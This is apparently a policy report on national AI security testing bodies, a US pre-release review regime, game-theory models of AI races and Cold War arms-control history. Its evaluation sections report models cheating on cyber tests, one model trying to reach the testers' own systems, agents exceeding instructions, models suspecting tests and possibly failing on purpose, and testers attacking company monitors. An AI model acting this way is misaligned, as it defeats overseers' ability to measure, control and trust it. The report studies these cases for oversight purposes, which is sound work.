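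In February 2026, the institute estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months. At that rate, models would need about 26 months to get from 16 minutes to 12 hours, the length of the longest task in the set. By May 2026, less than eight months after Sonnet 4.5 came out, Mythos Preview completed every task of eight hours or more on every attempt. The comparison is rough, because only six tasks are that long and few of them have timings from real experts, but a ministry that planned around the February trend would have prepared too slowly.

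The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once somebody had given it a way in. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, because the test networks had no human defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

Anthropic had no legal duty to act on these findings. Usually the institute passes what it learns to the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. This works best for flaws in safeguards. The institute's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of a new version of ChatGPT, and OpenAI could then try to block that method. General hacking skill is much harder to remove, because the same skill makes the model useful to programmers and defenders. So after the Mythos test, the institute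 advised organisations that attackers might target to install security updates, control who can log in, and keep good records of activity on their networks.

### How far to trust a result

The lack of defenders in the ranges makes a model look more dangerous than it is, but the limit on the length of each attempt can make it look less dangerous. The institute limited each attempt to 100 million tokens (the words and fragments of words that a model reads and writes), and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. An attacker with more money could let it run for longer.

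The AI Security Institute also found that models cheated in all its evaluations of cyber capability. It regards its count as a minimum because its monitor may miss cases. In one evaluation, the testers had set up a task wrongly, making it impossible to solve. The model tried to reach the institute's own systems by running code on an outside service, which set off a security alert but did no damage. A tester who looked only at final scores could mistake successful cheating for a different kind of hacking skill.

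The AI Security Institute has also found that models often suspect they are being tested. A model that behaves well in a test may behave differently with a customer, so a good result on honesty or obedience is weaker evidence than it looks. Results showing that a model has a dangerous ability are more reliable, because a model cannot fake breaking into a network, though it could fail on purpose.

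Testing can itself cause harm. The agents that exceeded their instructions during the institute's July test had internet access because the testers wanted to give them the tools a real attacker would have. Afterwards the institute, one of the best-equipped government testers in the world, paused its riskiest cyber evaluations for several weeks. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes how it tightened internet controls, began to monitor tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed them. By 1 October the institute could resume most of its work.

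### The main public bodies compared

Britain, the United States, the European Union and China have divided the work very differently.

| Body | Staff | Money | Legal powers over developers | Access to models | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical staff | £66 million a year | None | Voluntary, often before release | Part of a government department |
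| US center (CAISSI, formerly CAISI) | No reliable current figure | About $10 million in 2026 | None | Voluntary agreements, often before release | Part of the Commerce Department |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 in 2025, many in other kinds of work | About €9 million put out to tender in 2025 for outside technical help; total unclear | Can demand information, order changes and impose fines | By right, mainly for models on the EU market | Part of the European Commission |
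| China's AI Safety and Development Association | A network of existing institutes | Unknown | None | Depends on its members | Close ties to the state |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | No figure for AI work | Unknown | Can keep a service off the market | By right, before a public launch | Answers to the Communist Party leadership |

Published figures suggest that Britain has the most technical depth. Its AI Security Institute has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. The institute describes its access to companies' development methods as "privileged", but The Star reported that its researchers receive no information about how companies train the top models. Its actual access is probably somewhere between these accounts. By July 2026 the institute was attacking companies' internal monitoring systems to find their weaknesses, which it could not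 have done from outside, but companies are not required to tell it how they train their models.

The latest British Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The last Spending Review had already provided £200 million. The government has not said how it will split the £500 million, so the figure is a poor guide to the institute's future size. If a tenth went to testing, it would equal about nine months of the institute's current funding. Most of the money could reasonably go to the hospitals and councils, which have far more computers to protect.

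The EU's position is almost the reverse of Britain's. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents and access to a general-purpose model, evaluate it, and order the developer to reduce a serious risk. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. But many of the office's staff write guidance, fund research or promote the use of AI. To use its powers well against a company with thousands of engineers, the office will need more people who can recognise when an answer is evasive.

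China assigns expertise and enforcement to different bodies. Its AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese researchers presented in Paris in February 2025 as a counterpart to foreign institutes, brings together universities, laboratories and state think tanks. The Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, holds the enforcement power. Since August 2023 it has required companies to pass a security assessment and register before they offer many kinds of generative AI service to the public. By the end of 2024 it had registered 302 services.

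These assessments have largely concerned content, including political content, and they do not cover models that a company uses only internally. China therefore has strong control over which models reach the public, but it designed that control mainly for a different danger from those that concern the British institute. Some Chinese researchers do study those dangers. In 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests that covered help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, as well as loss of control.

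None of the four governments has given its testers the independence of a court or a central bank. Each government also wants its AI industry to grow. The American center was given two new names in sixteen months, which shows that a minister can change a testing body's instructions.

### The American review before release

The US government can do more than the American center's small budget suggests, because other agencies now test models too. On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that invites AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). Trump had abandoned an earlier draft with a 90-day window.

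The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, leads the technical work. It works with the civilian cyber defence agency and the American center's parent body on secret tests of cyber ability, according to Tom's Hardware. The NSA's director then decides which models are "covered frontier models", according to a briefing on Mondaq, which republishes law firms' articles. The developer of a covered model can submit it for testing and choose, together with the government, which "trusted partners" will get it early. These might include companies that run critical infrastructure, which could then fix their software before attackers had the same model.

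The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expected the review to build on the center's existing tests and its voluntary agreements with developers. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft, quotes a clause under which the order cannot be read to authorize mandatory licensing.

Companies may not feel free to refuse, however. A second briefing on Mondaq warned that taking part could become nearly mandatory, because companies that refuse risk harm to their reputation and scrutiny on national security grounds. The Pentagon had already declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a disagreement. Two people quoted in CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) said that by July the administration was deciding which companies and agencies could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic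 and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official replied that the government does not approve companies' releases. In September the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* called the review only nominally voluntary.

Secrecy makes it hard to judge who is right. The White House finalised the detailed framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. More than a month later, outsiders still did not know which models it covered or whether it barred companies from sharing models with foreign governments, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini noted that the order sets no deadlines for the government's replies and gives a developer little chance to contest a designation. The government has good reason to keep the test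 questions secret, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass, but that reason does not justify keeping the rules secret.

On 4 October Trump announced another body, an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). Five days later the task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

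Such reports could fill a serious gap, since several of that year's incidents were discovered only when companies searched old records. But Congress had passed no law requiring the reports, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that did not report. An intelligence chief can combine the reports with what American spies know about foreign attackers. But he is less likely than a civilian regulator to publish them, and other companies could learn from them only if he did.

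### How governments build expertise

Money is the most obvious obstacle to hiring experts. The British institute pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 a year, and many of them turned down packages worth millions at AI companies. Some described their time there as a "tour of duty". The institute can attract them because it offers early access to models and a chance to influence policy. A ministry that offered neither would find it much harder to hire them at the same salary.

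Staff who come from companies and may go back create conflicts of interest. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and as of May 2026 could soon be worth $900 billion, so selling was expensive. Few governments can expect everyone they hire to do the same, but they can require staff to declare their shares and bar them from working on tests of a former employer's models.

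Borrowing staff is cheaper than hiring them permanently. A 1970 American law lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, state governments and some non-profit bodies for up to two years at a time. Governments can also lend staff to each other. The agreement that the British and American institutes signed in April 2024 provided for transfers of experts. A borrowed specialist brings current knowledge, but the agency may lose it when the loan ends.

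People who test AI models for biological or nuclear knowledge often need a security clearance. Vetting for the most sensitive work can take months, and the British system usually expects applicants to have lived in the country for years. This complicates hiring in a field where talent moves between countries. Xander Davies, who leads the British institute's red team, is an American who came from Harvard. A government can work around this by having people without clearance build the testing software while a smaller cleared group writes the dangerous questions and marks the answers.

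Testers also need computing power. Ten attempts at one cyber range, with a limit of 100 million tokens each, can use a billion tokens for a single model. A government that can supply only a tenth of that may conclude that a model is safe when it only ran out of tokens.

Officials can practise for an emergency. In June 2024 the American cyber defence agency held what it called the federal government's first tabletop exercise on AI security incidents, with more than 50 specialists from government and industry. In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through an invented crisis and decide whom they would call and what they would shut down. Australian officials might have learned from such an exercise that their Medicare agency checked the inbox for reports of security flaws only once a day.

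Exercises achieve little if nobody acts on their findings. In 2016 the British government rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and concluded that the country's plans were inadequate for a severe one. It had not carried out all the recommendations when Covid-19 arrived in 2020.

### Goodwill or legal powers

Specialists can only test models they have access to. On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates American cyber policy. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute and limited it to American organisations. *OpenAI and Anthropic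 could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) notes that this was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model.

A senior American official said the United States wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners. This is reasonable for a few weeks, but British hospitals run much of the same software, and delaying Britain's access leaves them exposed for longer. The administration reversed its request in October, and the institute regained access after 17 days.

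In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) concluded that the institute can no longer take its access to companies' models for granted. It cannot compel a company to share a model, and only new legislation could give it that power. They suggested that it put more effort into work that does not depend on early access, such as setting standards for private testing firms and researching how to verify international agreements.

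Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, has put more weight on expertise than on law. In his October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he recalled that early laws to protect children in factories achieved little until Parliament created an inspectorate in 1833, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. The example also supports the critics, because the 1833 act gave those inspectors the right to enter a factory without the owner's consent, and Narayan's testers have no such right. He did promise to legislate "wherever necessary".

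Defenders of the voluntary approach can point to the dozens of vulnerabilities the institute has found in models before their release. According to the UK government's 2025 report on AI trends, safeguards also improved between generations of models while the institute was working with the companies. The time its testers needed to find a general way around the safeguards rose from minutes to several hours. The institute can't claim all the credit, because the companies had their own reasons to improve, and it has still found major gaps in every leading model it has tested. Companies may also share more with an adviser than with an inspector who can fine them.

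That last argument is weakest for companies with something to hide, which matter most and are the least likely to volunteer. A legal right of access that the institute seldom used would deal with this better than goodwill alone. A separate regulator could have the power to fine companies, which would leave the testers free to work closely with them.

However, such a law would probably not have prevented the dispute in September. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model there, but Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 in the country. Even if it had been, the company would have faced contradictory demands from two governments, and its headquarters, most of its staff and many of its data centres are in the United States. Only an understanding with the US government could have protected the institute's access.

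### What smaller states can do

A country without a frontier developer does not need to replicate the British institute. The institute gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and several other national bodies already use it. In June 2026 it published parts of its other testing software. Ten engineers on the highest ordinary British salary would cost £1.45 million a year, before computing and overheads. A team that size could test the open-weight models that people in its country use, without any company's permission.

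A small state's testing team would do best to run tests that nobody else is likely to run. A laboratory in London has little reason to check whether a model's safeguards work in Icelandic or Khmer, or whether the model gives sound advice about another country's benefits system. A small state can also test the particular model that its tax office wants to buy, and make the developer's cooperation a condition of the contract. It cannot easily repeat secret tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons, so it will have to trust a larger ally for those.

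On 30 November 2026, Burnham offered to open the British institute's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think Britain is well placed to act as an honest broker, because the institute belongs to neither AI superpower. The offer seems sincere but is vague. The institute has a little over 100 technical staff, too few to serve dozens of governments in addition to its own, and it may need a developer's consent before it passes on what it learned from an unreleased model. After September, it may also need to consider how Washington would react. Training, test methods and help during an incident would be easier to share than the models.

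Australia is an example of what such help can achieve. Leung visited its leaders in 2025, Australia opened its own institute in 2026, and in May the two institutes agreed to share research findings and good evaluation practice. But when OpenAI reported the Medicare breach in September, nobody told the Australian institute for nine days. A small country can fix this kind of failure cheaply by naming one office that answers at any hour and telling every agency and AI developer how to reach it.

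## What can talks achieve before there is an agreement?

Governments often talk for years before they agree to anything binding. In that time they can agree on definitions, establish facts that both sides accept, and get to know the officials they would have to call in an emergency. They can also get a better idea of what the other side intends. Intentions matter a great deal, but they are the hardest thing to learn by talking, because a government that plans to cheat will say much the same as one that doesn't.

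### A game that turns on trust

Suppose two rival states, A and B, must each decide whether to hold back on a risky kind of AI development or race ahead with it. The table gives invented payoffs, with A's first in each cell. Higher numbers are better.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Game theorists call this an assurance game, a trust dilemma or a stag hunt. The last name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while each is tempted to run after a passing hare. Both states prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome, so neither wants to exploit the other. But a state does worst if it alone holds back, so each will race if it expects the other to.

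Suppose A believes that B will show restraint with probability p. Restraint then gives A an average of 4p, while racing gives it 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is therefore the better choice only if p is above two-thirds. If each government thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the other will show restraint, both will race, even though both would prefer that neither did.

Talks could raise p, but they could also reduce how much trust restraint requires. Suppose the two sides arrange some form of early warning, so that a state restraining alone would soon find out and could resume its work before it fell far behind. If this raises the payoff of restraint alone from 0 to 1, the average payoff of restraint is 1 + 3p, and p has to exceed only one half for restraint to be the better choice. The two governments at 60 per cent will now both restrain, though neither trusts the other any more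 than before.

Shared facts about the danger can have the same effect. If scientists convinced both governments that a mutual race was worth only 1 to each, the threshold would again fall from two-thirds to one half, even without early warning.

The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma if the payoff for racing alone is 5. A then does better by racing whatever B does, getting 5 instead of 4 if B restrains and 2 instead of 0 if B races. A would race even if it were certain that B would restrain, so talk alone would not change A's choice. The two states would first have to change the payoffs, for example by agreeing on penalties and a way to detect cheating.

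### Which game are governments playing?

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, worked out when a race for AI would be one game or the other. In their model, two countries each choose between a normal and an accelerated programme. The country that develops artificial general intelligence first receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added risk of disaster. If only one accelerates, the other still has a chance x, less than one half, of coming first.

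Accelerating alone therefore adds (0.5 − x)(A − B) to a country's expected reward. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if this is more than c, and in a coordination game much like the one above if it is less. Suppose the prize (A) is 10, second place (B) is worth 2, and x is one quarter. Accelerating alone then adds 0.25 × 8, or 2. Officials who put the harm from the added risk (c) at 1 will accelerate whatever the other side does, while officials who put it at 3 will hold back if they expect the other side to do the same.

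The kind of game two countries are in depends partly on what their officials believe about the risks and rewards, and talks can change those beliefs. Abraham and colleagues assumed that both countries see the risks and rewards in the same way, but real governments may not. One may think it is in a prisoner's dilemma while the other does not.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) compares the harm of losing control of a superhuman AI with the benefit of winning the race safely. It assumes that a country which races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The paper's formulas cover a winner-takes-all race between two equally capable states, with little uncertainty about whether the technology is possible. Both states race if their leaders think a catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. If leaders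 think it would be more than about 8.9 times as bad, each state pauses even if the other races. The outcome depends on trust, and so leaves room for diplomacy, only between those two values.

When one state is well ahead, another possible outcome in the model is that the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. Reassuring the laggard would not help, because it is racing out of ambition, not fear. Roussel and colleagues think there is little room for a mutual pause now, but that the room is growing because officials are more worried. Their evidence includes the founding of the American AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration has since renamed and redirected. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

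*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues more confidently that the race is an assurance game. It says the usual reason for racing is that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, but that a technology that powerful would also give rivals a reason to attack the project before it was finished, and would threaten its makers if they lost control of it. A state that believes the argument for racing should therefore prefer that nobody race.

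*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) also arrives at a stag hunt, but only after raising the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 to reflect the benefits of deterrence and cooperation. That number is a judgment, and someone who thought cooperation less useful could choose a lower one and get a prisoner's dilemma.

Much depends on how bad it would be to lose the AI race. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that advanced AI would let any country disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. If he is right, the loser would keep its nuclear deterrent, and a country that raced while its rival held back would gain less than many people fear. But leaders act on what they believe, so in the same collection Karl Mueller of RAND advises a country in the lead not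 to exaggerate its AI's military power to an insecure rival. That is difficult for the US government because AI companies have strong reasons to impress investors.

### Why a promise is weak evidence

If Washington and Beijing were in an assurance game, promising each other restraint might not be enough, for a reason the game theorist Robert Aumann gave in 1990. In the game above, A gains by persuading B to restrain, whatever A itself plans to do. If A plans to restrain, it gets 4 instead of 0, and if it secretly plans to race, it gets 3 instead of 2. A will therefore promise restraint in either case, so B learns nothing from the promise.

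*Pre-Play Communication and Credibility* (Charness, 1998) tested the argument on students in Barcelona who played for small sums of money. One version of the game had the same two-thirds threshold as the example above. Without messages, players chose the cooperative action 40 per cent of the time, and both players in a pair did so only 21 per cent of the time. When one player could first send a non-binding written message saying what they intended to do, those figures rose to 90 and 84 per cent. Most senders kept their word, and most receivers believed them.

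Two variations had very different results. In a prisoner's dilemma, 79 per cent of messages promised cooperation, but players cooperated only 10 per cent of the time. In another version of the stag hunt, the receiver knew that the sender had chosen an action before writing the message. Receivers cooperated after a cooperative message only a little over half the time, and the results were statistically indistinguishable from those without messages.

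Students playing for about $10 are a poor guide to states that fear for their survival. Clark, Kay and Sefton also found a weaker effect when both players sent messages at once, as cooperation rose only from 19 to 42 per cent. Still, the experiments suggest that Aumann's argument is too strong when people talk before they have made up their minds, and about right when they talk afterwards. Talks may reveal a good deal about a government whose officials are still arguing about whether to race, but will reveal little about one that has already funded a secret programme.

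A signal is more convincing if sending it would hurt a state that planned to race. For example, letting foreign specialists watch the testing of a new model would reduce an honest government's privacy, but it could ruin the plans of a government that was secretly racing. Mueller warns that even real restraint changes a country's reputation slowly, because foreign officials notice whatever fits their suspicions. They will also believe a state's actions over its words when the two conflict.

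Verification goes further because it lets one side see for itself what the other is doing. Katzke and Futerman point out that it need not be perfect in an assurance game. In the example, a state has to be only two-thirds sure that its rival will show restraint, and a better outcome from mutual restraint would lower that threshold. In a prisoner's dilemma, inspectors would have to catch cheating often enough, and the penalty be large enough, to remove the temptation to cheat.

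### The scientists in Geneva and the test ban

The United States and the Soviet Union tried most of these ideas in their negotiations over nuclear testing. Barth recounts in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* that the two sides were deadlocked from 1946 to 1957 because the United States wanted a working system of controls before any ban, and the Soviet Union wanted the ban first. In April 1958 President Eisenhower urged the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to let scientists work out how to detect nuclear tests before the diplomats negotiated. Khrushchev, who had dismissed such meetings as a delaying tactic, agreed a month later.

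Scientists from four Western and four Eastern countries met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. They compared sound waves, radioactive debris, seismic waves and radio signals as ways to detect a nuclear explosion, then designed a worldwide network of 160 to 170 land stations and about ten ships. They agreed that the network would have a good chance of identifying explosions as small as one kiloton, except underground, where an explosion looks much like an earthquake.

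The Soviet side gave up more than its rivals had expected. According to Scoville's inside account, *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, which the CIA later declassified, Soviet scientists first proposed 100 stations and Western scientists about 650. The Soviet delegation eventually accepted 15 to 20 stations on its territory, each with at least 30 staff. It also accepted foreign observers on some flights over that territory and agreed in principle to inspections of suspicious sites.

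Many American delegates had arrived believing that the Soviet Union wanted a ban it could cheat on. Scoville wrote that the conference changed the minds of all the Western representatives with whom the subject came up. One reason was that the Soviet scientists kept asking for a system sensitive enough to detect one-kiloton explosions, which a government planning secret tests would not have wanted. This was better evidence of Soviet intentions than a promise would have been, though the demand still carried fairly little risk for Moscow because the scientists' conclusions bound nobody. Scoville predicted that Moscow would openly abandon a ban before it would risk being caught violating one. In 1961 the Soviet Union did openly end a voluntary pause in testing.

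The agreement on the science soon broke down. The experts had based their conclusions about underground tests on a single American explosion. Data from further American tests suggested that small explosions were harder to identify than the experts had thought. When scientists from the two sides met again in late 1959, they disagreed about the instruments, the statistics and which measurements to include.

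The Americans calculated that a one-kiloton explosion would have a seismic magnitude of 3.65, and the Soviets put it at 4.2. The difference mattered because weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones. On the American figure, a monitoring system would have to distinguish such an explosion from about 25,000 similar earthquakes a year. The Soviet delegation's final figure was 3,000. Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality, even though the Americans were divided over a test ban. He found no evidence that either side was arguing in bad faith.

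After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the American and Soviet governments tried harder to reach an agreement. In August 1963 they and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It allowed underground tests, so the countries could check compliance with their own instruments, without inspectors on each other's soil.

The scientists had helped by showing which kind of test was hardest to detect, so the politicians knew what to leave out. But reaching a treaty also took a frightening crisis and leaders willing to accept half of what they had wanted. Richards and Zavales found in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* that all the main technical issues in monitoring a complete ban had become apparent by 1963. A treaty banning all tests did not open for signature until 1996, and it has never entered into force.

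### How experts carried ideas between governments

Scientists also influenced arms control between formal conferences. In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) argued that a community of American experts did much to create the idea of nuclear arms control and helped it spread abroad. Political scientists call such a group an "epistemic community", a network of specialists who share beliefs about what causes a problem and what would help. Leaders had no nuclear war to learn from, so they had to rely on theories and models, which gave influence to the people who could build them.

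A well-known example is missile defence. In 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that defences against missiles would only lead each side to build more missiles. Kosygin thought it absurd to limit a purely defensive weapon. Over the next five years, Soviet scientists heard the American argument repeatedly at unofficial meetings such as the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. In 1972 the two countries signed a treaty limiting missile defences. The Soviet Union had other reasons to sign, since its own defences worked poorly and it feared a costly competition with American engineers.

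Adler noted that the American community was really several factions that shared some common ground against their domestic rivals. This is encouraging for AI, where experts disagree about how likely a loss of control is. They could recommend a common way to report incidents, for example, without first settling that question.

The 1959 meeting shows the limits of relying on experts. Scientists from rival countries can agree on general theory and still disagree along national lines once a particular measurement has consequences for their governments. One precaution would be to agree in advance how to run a test and interpret its results, before anyone knows which side they will favour.

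### A telephone line and rules for ships

The hotline between Washington and Moscow also began as an idea in unsuccessful talks. The background note to the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) that created it traces the subject to 1954, when the Soviet Union proposed safeguards against surprise attack. In early 1962, the two governments submitted draft treaties on complete disarmament to a conference in Geneva. According to a history of the hotline by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, neither draft had much chance of being adopted, but they included provisions for rapid communication between heads of government.

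During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, an important message from Khrushchev took about half a day to reach President Kennedy in readable form. The American and Soviet governments signed a memorandum to set up a hotline on 20 June 1963. Kennedy called it "a limited but practical step" and hoped that broader agreements would follow (Kennedy, 1963). Earlier talks had not produced enough political will to build the hotline, but because of them, officials already had a proposal when their leaders wanted one.

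The original hotline was a teleprinter link. According to FAS's *Hotline*, American officials thought governments should generally reserve it for emergencies, such as a military crisis moving too fast for ordinary diplomacy. The United States and the Soviet Union both used it during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, each to keep the other from misreading its naval movements.

A hotline between governments is useful only if both sides answer it. On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Washington called it a spy balloon, and Beijing said it was a weather balloon that had blown off course. The US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart that day. China refused, although the two defence ministries had set up a telephone link in 2008. China's ministry said that the United States had not created the right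 atmosphere for a call. American officials tend to see a call as a way to manage a crisis, while Chinese officials have often treated it as a favour they can withdraw to show displeasure. The talks that set up the link had not produced a shared view of when to use it.

In the 1960s, American and Soviet naval ships and aircraft regularly harassed one another, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days. Naval officers from the two countries reached an understanding, which their governments signed in 1972 as the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It told commanders to avoid simulated attacks on each other's ships and to use agreed signals when manoeuvring close by. It did not limit the number of ships or where they could sail.

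The talks succeeded partly because the negotiators were naval officers who understood the danger and wanted to avoid the same accidents. They could not agree on a fixed minimum distance between ships, so they left it out. They also agreed to meet every year to review recent incidents, and these meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, when many other contacts stopped.

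Incidents became less frequent, but the agreement could not prevent deliberate ones. In 1988 Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because the governments disagreed about the right to sail through Soviet territorial waters. An agreement of this kind works best when neither side wants a collision. Similarly, the developers of the AI agents that broke into foreign computers in 2026 did not intend the break-ins.

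### From shared research to binding limits

Talks to protect the ozone layer succeeded even though they began without commitments to act. By the early 1980s, scientists suspected that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Governments could not agree on cuts. In March 1985 they signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to do research and share information but set no limits on CFCs. They also called for negotiations on a protocol to control CFCs, if possible by 1987.

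Two months later, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. In September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They later tightened this requirement to an almost complete phase-out.

The Vienna talks gave governments a place to discuss the new evidence and a deadline for responding, but the Montreal Protocol also depended on other things. A few companies made most CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell substitutes. The protocol restricted trade with countries that didn't join, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. AI also has few leading developers, but nobody can sell a harmless substitute for a more capable model.

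### When talks failed

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for an international authority to control nuclear materials. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were in place, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union proposed instead to ban and destroy the weapons first. That year a UN committee of scientists, including Soviet members, found that the technical facts did not rule out effective control, but the two governments still did not agree. The plan would have left the United States with the knowledge of how to build a bomb while stopping the Soviet Union from acquiring it. Joseph Stalin wanted a bomb of his own, and Soviet scientists tested one in 1949.

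No reassurance could have persuaded Stalin that mutual restraint was his best outcome. A government far ahead in AI should expect the same response from its rivals if it proposes freezing development at current levels.

The Biological Weapons Convention shows what can happen when governments leave verification out of an agreement. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and soon afterwards greatly expanded its secret biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted only in 1992 that the military was responsible.

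Later talks failed to add a way to check compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. From 1995 to 2001, diplomats negotiated over a system of declarations and visits to laboratories. The United States then rejected the draft because it thought the visits would expose military and commercial secrets without catching determined cheats. The convention did establish a norm, and few governments now openly defend biological weapons. But the norm did not stop the Soviet programme or give other countries a reliable way to discover it.

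### Do talks only buy time?

Sceptics of talks with a rival fear that the rival will use the time to catch up. The test ban talks lend this fear some support. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain all stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated. The Soviet Union prepared for new tests while the talks continued, and on 1 September 1961 it began a series of dozens, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks later, but needed until April 1962 to resume atmospheric tests.

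However, the Soviet Union gained its advantage from an unverified pause, not from the meetings themselves. A government that keeps working on its defences and technology while it talks gives a rival little extra time. The United States tightened its controls on AI chips in November 2026, the month AI talks with China were due.

Talks can also do harm by making a government too trusting. In the first game, the rival's true chance of restraint might be 50 per cent, while friendly meetings persuade officials that it is 70 per cent. That is above the two-thirds threshold, so they choose restraint and earn 2 on average, when racing would have earned them 2.5. The loss could be much larger with other numbers. Officials who return from talks with a better opinion of the other side should therefore be able to name something it did, as Scoville could, and not only something it said.

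A related objection is that ministers hold talks instead of doing something useful. This is hard to test, because nobody can observe what they would have done otherwise. Six years of negotiation over biological weapons inspections ended with no inspections, and may have made it easier for governments to put off other measures. The best protection is to agree on what the talks should produce and by when, as the governments in Vienna did. If officials have met for a year without exchanging working telephone numbers, their governments should change or end the talks.

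Neither the hotline nor the Incidents at Sea Agreement depended on the United States and the Soviet Union agreeing to limit their weapons. Talks on AI could likewise be useful even if hopes for an international treaty on AI safety seem "fanciful", as Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 (quoted in the forum post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*). The German Marshall Fund made a similar case before the meeting between Trump and Xi in September 2026. It conceded that recent talks between the United States and China had yielded little but frustration, but thought they could prepare for more serious coordination later.

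### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Most of this history concerns nuclear weapons, which differ from AI in ways that matter for talks. Instruments thousands of kilometres away can detect a nuclear explosion because it shakes the ground or scatters radioactive debris. Training an AI model does neither, and a satellite photograph of a data centre does not show what the centre is used for.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI are almost indistinguishable, and both are becoming part of ordinary work across the economy. Inspections close enough to detect cheating would also reveal military and industrial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel that gives military AI distinct hardware or safety protocols, so that outsiders can tell it from civilian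 AI. This could make an AI arms race easier to monitor, but it would do little about loss of control, which could begin with a civilian system.

Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about limits that apply only to superintelligence. They argue that a project to build it would need enormous data centres that other states could see, and that no economy depends on superintelligence yet because it does not exist. They concede that the project would be harder to see if developers learned to train such a system across many smaller sites or with much less computing power. Companies also build their most capable models for commercial use, so a superintelligence project might look like the next version of an ordinary product until quite late.

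AI also changes so fast that the facts negotiators agree on can soon be out of date. Five years passed between the Geneva conference and the test ban, and a few new explosions were enough to upset the scientists' conclusions. In 2026 the AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos Preview could not complete a simulated attack on industrial equipment, but that finding was out of date within weeks. Experts from rival countries would do better to agree on how to test a model than on what current models can do.

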